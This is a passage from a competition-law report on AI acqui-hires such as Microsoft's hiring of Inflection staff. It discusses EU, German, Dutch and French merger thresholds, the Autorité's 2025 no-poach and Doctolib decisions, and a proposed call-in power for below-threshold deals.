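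The Commission nonetheless said the deal was a concentration. In its view, Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, while what remained of Inflection had announced that it was moving to a different business. The Commission called this a structural change in the market. Its reasoning differs a little from the CMA's, because it considered what happened to the start-up as well as what the buyer received. The Commission's case would have been weaker if Inflection had kept enough staff to go on developing Pi as before.

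This was a statement in a closed procedure, so it binds no one, and Microsoft had no decision to challenge in court. It shows how the Commission would probably approach the next such deal, if it had jurisdiction.

The Commission did not name the seven states. The Netherlands was one of them, but it is unclear whether France was. The Dutch competition authority (ACM) said in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it had been concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant. It described Pi as a success whose user base had grown substantially in a short time. The CMA's evidence for early 2024 suggests that this growth had stalled by the time of the deal, at least in the UK.

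The ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, said that the ability to assess this type of acquisition "does not exist at this moment". That was true of the Netherlands and, for this deal, of the Commission, but the UK had just assessed the deal. The ACM wanted a call-in power to examine selected deals below the thresholds. This would also restore its ability to refer such deals to the Commission, because it would have jurisdiction of its own.

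Microsoft welcomed the outcome. A spokesperson said that hiring talent promotes competition and should not count as a merger, according to Foo in *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*. These are separate claims, because a deal can promote competition and still be a merger. Authorities often clear such mergers. Microsoft had some support for the first claim. It gave the CMA several examples of AI teams that had moved from established companies to start-ups, which then became strong competitors. The Inflection deal was different because it took a team out of a competitor.

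### Germany: a price above the threshold, but too few users

Germany was the obvious place to try next because its merger rules include a deal-value threshold. On 29 November 2024 the Bundeskartellamt announced that the hiring, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, was a de facto takeover of Inflection and therefore a merger under German law. The deal's value also exceeded the €400 million threshold.

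However, the Bundeskartellamt decided that Pi had too few users in Germany for Inflection to have substantial operations there, and closed the case without considering whether the deal harmed competition. It did not publish the number of users or say how many would have been enough.

In 2023, the German competition authority had also regarded Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger without a sufficient link to Germany. Mundt presented the Inflection case as proof that German law can cover unconventional takeovers. That is a fair reading of how the law defines a merger, but his authority had no jurisdiction over either deal.

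### An illustration: the deal under the French thresholds of 2024

The Autorité never ruled on the Microsoft–Inflection deal, so this report applies the ordinary French thresholds of 2024 to it only as an illustration. They required notification if the companies' combined worldwide turnover was above €150 million and at least two of them each had turnover above €50 million in France.

1. **Is it a concentration?** Assume that it is, as the British, EU and German authorities all concluded. If it isn't, the thresholds are irrelevant.
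2. **Is combined worldwide turnover above €150 million?** Yes. Microsoft's turnover alone was more than a thousand times that.
3. **Did Microsoft have more than €50 million of turnover in France?** Almost certainly, though the published decisions give no French figure.
4. **Did Inflection have more than €50 million of turnover in France?** Almost certainly not. Pi was free, and Microsoft told the CMA it believed that Inflection had not yet made money from its products. The deal drops out here.

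Inflection was far below the threshold. If it had charged €20 a month for Pi, it would have needed more than 208,000 subscribers in France paying for a full year to reach it. The reported price of $650 million makes no difference, because the French test had no deal-value threshold. Even a German-style deal-value threshold might not have covered the deal, since the Autorité would have had to decide whether Pi had enough users in France.

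After *Illumina/Grail*, France could not refer the deal to the Commission either. That left the rules on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance. The Autorité did not fine a below-threshold merger as an abuse of dominance until November 2025, in a case about online medical appointments, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *French Competition Law Newsletter* (2025).

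## 2025 and 2026: what France has done since

The French decisions most relevant to the opinion's concerns came from outside AI. In 2025 the Autorité fined engineering companies for agreeing not to hire each other's staff, and the medical-booking company Doctolib for buying its main competitor. It also began work on a power to review small mergers. Meanwhile, Parliament raised the notification thresholds, which exempted more deals from compulsory review.

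### No-poach agreements between engineering companies

On 11 June 2025 the Autorité fined three companies a total of €29.5 million for no-poach agreements. The companies provide engineering, technology consulting and IT services, so they mainly sell their employees' work. According to LexBlog, this was the Autorité's first decision to treat such agreements as infringements in their own right. In the 2017 floor-coverings case, hiring was a secondary issue in a case about a price cartel.

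The Autorité de la concurrence's *No-poach practices* (2025) describes two "gentlemen's agreements". From 2007 to 2016, Ausy (now Randstad Digital) and Alten agreed not to recruit each other's business managers. Expleo and Bertrandt had a broader agreement from February to September 2018, which also covered subcontractors and temporary workers. Both agreements applied even when the employee made the first contact, so people could lose a job offer because of an agreement they didn't know about.

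Ausy revealed the practices in 2018 through a leniency application, in which a member of a cartel reports it in return for a lower fine or none. The Autorité raided several companies that November. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 25-D-03 du 11 juin 2025* (2025) relies heavily on emails. In one from 2007, a member of Ausy's staff declined to pursue an Alten employee who had applied unprompted. Ausy dated the agreement to 2004, but the Autorité counted only from that email, the earliest clear proof. In February 2018, an Expleo director reminded four colleagues that the two companies would hire from each other only when strictly unavoidable and would give each other warning. A month later, Bertrandt's managers were told to report any approach to its staff so that the managing director could stop it.

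Alten replied that the agreement had affected only a small share of its recruitment. Expleo and Bertrandt said that their agreement had led to a refusal in just three of the 29 cases investigators had identified. The Autorité considered both arguments irrelevant because general no-poach agreements restrict competition by object. It did not measure the agreements' effects on pay or mobility, and said only that they may have harmed employees' prospects.

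The companies also argued that skilled staff were scarce. Expleo said the agreement was meant to prevent mass departures in a sector where companies competed for qualified people. The Autorité considered that scarcity made the agreement worse, because hiring is one of the main ways such companies compete. An AI start-up afraid of losing its researchers could make the same argument, but it would probably fail for the same reason.

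Alten was fined €24 million, Bertrandt €3.6 million and Expleo €1.9 million. Ausy paid no fine because it had reported the practices. The companies also had to publish a summary of the decision on LinkedIn. MLex reported that the decision faced several legal challenges.

### What partners may still promise each other

The Autorité was more lenient toward non-solicitation clauses in partnership contracts. It did not condemn those between Expleo and Bertrandt or between Ausy and Atos. It also cleared Ausy and Atos of a separate "non-aggression pact" on hiring because the evidence was insufficient.

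Expleo and Bertrandt had worked together on projects for the carmaker Renault. Like the unlawful agreement, their clauses barred each from hiring the other's staff even if the employee applied first. But the clauses covered only people who had worked on the joint bid or project, and the ones in the joint-bid contracts expired twelve months after the contract ended. Where a clause provided for compensation, the Autorité de la concurrence noted that nobody had ever paid it, despite known breaches, so occasional hires remained possible. It concluded that the clauses were meant to keep a team together until the job was done, and found no proof of harmful effects.

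Whether a clause should bind both sides depends on whose staff do the work. When two competitors bid together, each risks losing staff to the other. In an ordinary subcontract, the subcontractor's team carries out most of the project, so the Autorité saw little reason to stop the subcontractor from hiring the main contractor's people. It accepted a two-way clause in a 2019 subcontract because Bertrandt, the subcontractor, could call on Expleo's staff for the work.

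If a start-up and a cloud company assign twenty engineers to a joint model for one customer, a promise not to hire those engineers until a year after the project might well be lawful. A promise covering all of the start-up's researchers, with no end date, looks much more like what Alten and Ausy agreed. Even the first promise carries some risk, because the Autorité left open the possibility of condemning narrower clauses in other circumstances.

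The decision gives a start-up only limited protection against team hiring. The start-up can ask a partner not to recruit a project team for a limited time, but it can't ask this of the whole industry for all its staff. A large company that has no contract with it can still make offers to everyone at the start-up.

### Doctolib: an acquisition as an abuse of dominance

On 6 November 2025 the Autorité fined Doctolib, which runs an online booking service for medical appointments. Part of the case concerned its purchase of a competitor, MonDocteur, in July 2018. The deal was below the French thresholds, so nobody had reviewed it at the time. The Autorité used the *Towercast* judgment to examine it as an abuse of dominance.

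Under that judgment, it is not enough that a dominant company became stronger by buying a competitor. The authority has to show that the purchase substantially impeded competition, to the point where the only companies left in the market depend on the dominant one for their behaviour. The Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité fines Doctolib €4,665,000 for abusing its dominant position* sets out why it thought this test was met:

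- Doctolib's market share was above 50% throughout 2017–2022 and above 90% in some years.
- Its internal documents called MonDocteur "competitor #1" and spoke of a wish to "kill the product". One located the value of the deal in MonDocteur's "disappearance as a competitor".
- A document that Doctolib had commissioned predicted that it would "operate without any competition in France".
- The deal brought it 10,000 more healthcare professionals. Doctolib then raised its prices by more than it had first planned, and lost no customers even though other platforms charged less.

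Doctolib's total fine was €4,665,000, but only €50,000, about 1%, was for the acquisition. The rest was for exclusivity clauses and for making doctors subscribe to the booking service if they wanted the video-consultation service. The Autorité kept the acquisition fine low because the law had been uncertain before *Towercast*, which came almost five years after the purchase. That reason would not apply to a deal made today. *Doctolib's French antitrust sanction sends warning on acquisition strategies* (Comte, 2025) reports that French officials warned that future offenders could face higher fines and might have to undo their deals. Doctolib said it would appeal (PPC Land, *French regulators fine Doctolib €4.66 million for antitrust violations*).

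#### How much would carry over to a team hire

For team hires, the most useful point is that the Autorité can use what executives wrote to each other about why they wanted a deal, even years later. If executives at a dominant AI company described a team hire in emails as a way to eliminate a competing product, those emails would be strong evidence whether or not the company bought any shares.

Dominance would be much harder to prove. Doctolib had most of a national market, whereas Microsoft's own Copilot had only a small share of visits in the British case. Umberto Berkani, who heads the Autorité's investigations, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that when three companies share 80% of a market, it becomes complicated to establish that any one of them is dominant, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026).

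The evidence of harm would also be different. MonDocteur was Doctolib's main competitor and had paying customers, so the Autorité could track prices. Pi was a minor competitor with no price to track, so an authority would have to argue that innovation was lost or that other developers had difficulty finding engineers. Both are harder to document than a price rise.

The deal would also be hard to undo. An authority can order a company to sell a business it should not have bought, but it can't send engineers back to a former employer. It could perhaps end a licence or impose a fine, but the team might have changed employers again by then. In the Doctolib case, more than seven years passed between the purchase and the decision.

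### The proposed call-in power

Like the Dutch authority, the Autorité wants a call-in power for selected deals below the thresholds. On 14 January 2025 it opened a consultation on how to deal with such mergers. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority closes consultation on proposal amending competition law* lists three options:

- a call-in power based on criteria that include the size of the companies and the risk to competition;
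- compulsory notification for companies that earlier decisions had identified as having market power;
- no new review power, leaving the Autorité to act afterwards under the rules on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance.

Respondents strongly criticised compulsory notification for powerful companies, although it seems well suited to AI because large technology companies would have to report even tiny acquisitions. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Mergers below the control thresholds* explains that it could cover many harmless deals and still miss harmful ones by companies not on the list. Most respondents also thought action after the event should remain exceptional.

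The call-in power was better received among the 26 respondents. The Autorité announced on 10 April 2025 that it would pursue this option, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The French Competition Authority is Contemplating Introducing Call-In Powers* (2025). Ten countries in the European Economic Area already had a similar power. The French version would include a turnover threshold that companies could easily check, a link to France, a test for risks to competition and short deadlines. The Autorité also promised guidelines, partly because respondents feared that uncertainty would hurt small companies and start-ups. A founder who hopes to sell may find it harder to agree a price if the Autorité could still review the deal.

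It is unclear whether these criteria would cover an acqui-hire. Microsoft would easily meet a turnover threshold based on the buyer's sales, but a company like Inflection might not meet one based on the start-up's. Showing a link to France could be as difficult as showing one to Germany, where Pi had too few users. A call-in power over mergers would cover a team hire only if the hire counted as a concentration in French law, which the Autorité has not settled.

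Still, a call-in power would remove the largest obstacle in the Doctolib approach. Mondaq notes that it would cover deals that involve no dominant position. It should also let France refer such deals to the European Commission again. Companies might benefit too, because a deadline of some weeks or months is easier to plan around than a possible abuse case seven years later. Comte reported that Benoît Cœuré, the Autorité's president, acknowledged after the Doctolib decision that call-in powers would bring more legal certainty.

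The Autorité de la concurrence aimed to send the government a proposal by the end of 2025. HSF Kramer's *France raises merger control thresholds* (June 2026) reported that nobody had yet tabled a bill and that the timing was unclear. The introduction to the October round table *Concurrence vs. souveraineté* (Delaunay and Portmann, 2026) mentions an "extension" of the Autorité's call-in power as if it were already under way. The introduction cites no law, and a case from the end of September suggests that the Autorité had no such power.

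### Higher thresholds from September 2026

That case followed a rise in the ordinary merger thresholds. Since 1 September 2026, companies have had to notify a merger only if their combined worldwide turnover is above €250 million, up from €150 million, and at least two of them each have turnover above €80 million in France, up from €50 million. Separate thresholds apply to retail and the overseas territories.

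The Autorité had asked for the increase. The general thresholds dated from 2004, and the French economy had grown by 65% in nominal terms by December 2023, so the increase roughly restores their original level relative to the size of the economy. The number of notified deals rose by 59% between 2010 and 2025, and many raised no concerns. In *Adoption of the Economic Life Simplification Bill*, the Autorité expects that 20–30% of the deals companies used to notify will no longer need notification. It plans to spend the time saved on more problematic mergers, including predatory acquisitions, in which a powerful company buys a smaller one to remove a threat.

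Nothing has changed for start-ups with no sales, which were already far below the threshold, but more start-ups with sales now fall below it. A company selling a €20-a-month chatbot would now need more than 333,000 subscribers in France for a full year to reach the €80 million threshold, compared with 208,000 under the previous one. A company with a subscriber count between those two figures could be a serious competitor, and a large company could now buy it, or hire its team, without notifying the Autorité.

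The new thresholds ended one review within weeks. In June 2026, the concert promoter Live Nation had notified its purchase of Plénitude Arena, near Paris, Europe's largest indoor venue. The Autorité's staff spent months examining whether the deal would strengthen Live Nation's market power or restrict other promoters' access to the arena. Live Nation then withdrew its notification because the deal fell below the new thresholds. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Acquisition de Plénitude Arena par Live Nation* (2026), investigators had not ruled out harm to competition by then. The Autorité could only note the withdrawal and promise to stay vigilant. It wants a call-in power for this kind of deal.

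### The May 2026 hearing

On 5 May 2026, after the vote on the new thresholds but before they took effect, Berkani and his deputy Julien Neto discussed predatory acquisitions with the parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. Neto said the large digital companies build up their positions by buying smaller ones. Berkani said it was a rational strategy for an established company to spot promising innovators and absorb them, either to neutralise a threat or to take over the innovation. Both motives could apply to an acqui-hire, but neither official mentioned team hiring.

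Berkani was more worried about resources than about legal powers. He told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that French and European law already seemed solid, and that the Autorité had lost five full-time posts in two years. It had a little over 120 people in its investigation services and four data scientists, and lacked the resources to run its own investigations under the Digital Markets Act. When the chair asked which three changes in the law he would recommend, he did not mention a call-in power, although the Autorité had confirmed three weeks earlier that work on one was continuing. Such a power would be of limited use without staff to look for deals that companies don't have to report.

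### More team hires, and the Autorité's later work on AI

Large companies kept making deals like Microsoft's. On 28 June 2024, the day the opinion appeared, Amazon announced that it was hiring the founders and part of the team of Adept, a developer of AI agents, and licensing its technology. The FTC then asked Amazon for details, according to press reports. That August, Google rehired the two founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, hired some of its researchers and licensed its models. The US Department of Justice reportedly looked into the deal in 2025.

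Meta bought 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A month later, Google licensed technology from Windsurf, which makes AI coding software, and hired its chief executive and some of its engineers. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder.

These deals would raise different questions in a merger review. Meta acquired shares, so an authority could start with the usual test of how much influence those shares give Meta. Windsurf kept its product, customers and most of its staff, and another AI company, Cognition, bought it within days. It would therefore be harder to argue, as the European Commission did about Inflection, that what remained of the company was moving to a different business.

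The Commission published draft merger guidelines in April 2026. Séverine Schrameck, a competition lawyer at Cleary Gottlieb, told Delaunay and Portmann's round table that the guidelines were central to the debate about competition and sovereignty, especially because of their notion of resilience. Such guidelines govern how the Commission assesses mergers but do not change which ones it may review. Even if they gave full weight to harm in labour markets, they would not have let the Commission examine the Inflection deal after the *Illumina/Grail* judgment.

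The Autorité has since published a study of AI's energy use, in which it identified access to electricity as a risk to competition. In May 2026 it was also preparing an opinion on conversational agents, a category that includes Pi. According to the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), the G7 competition authorities are to discuss AI in Paris in December 2026, at its initiative.
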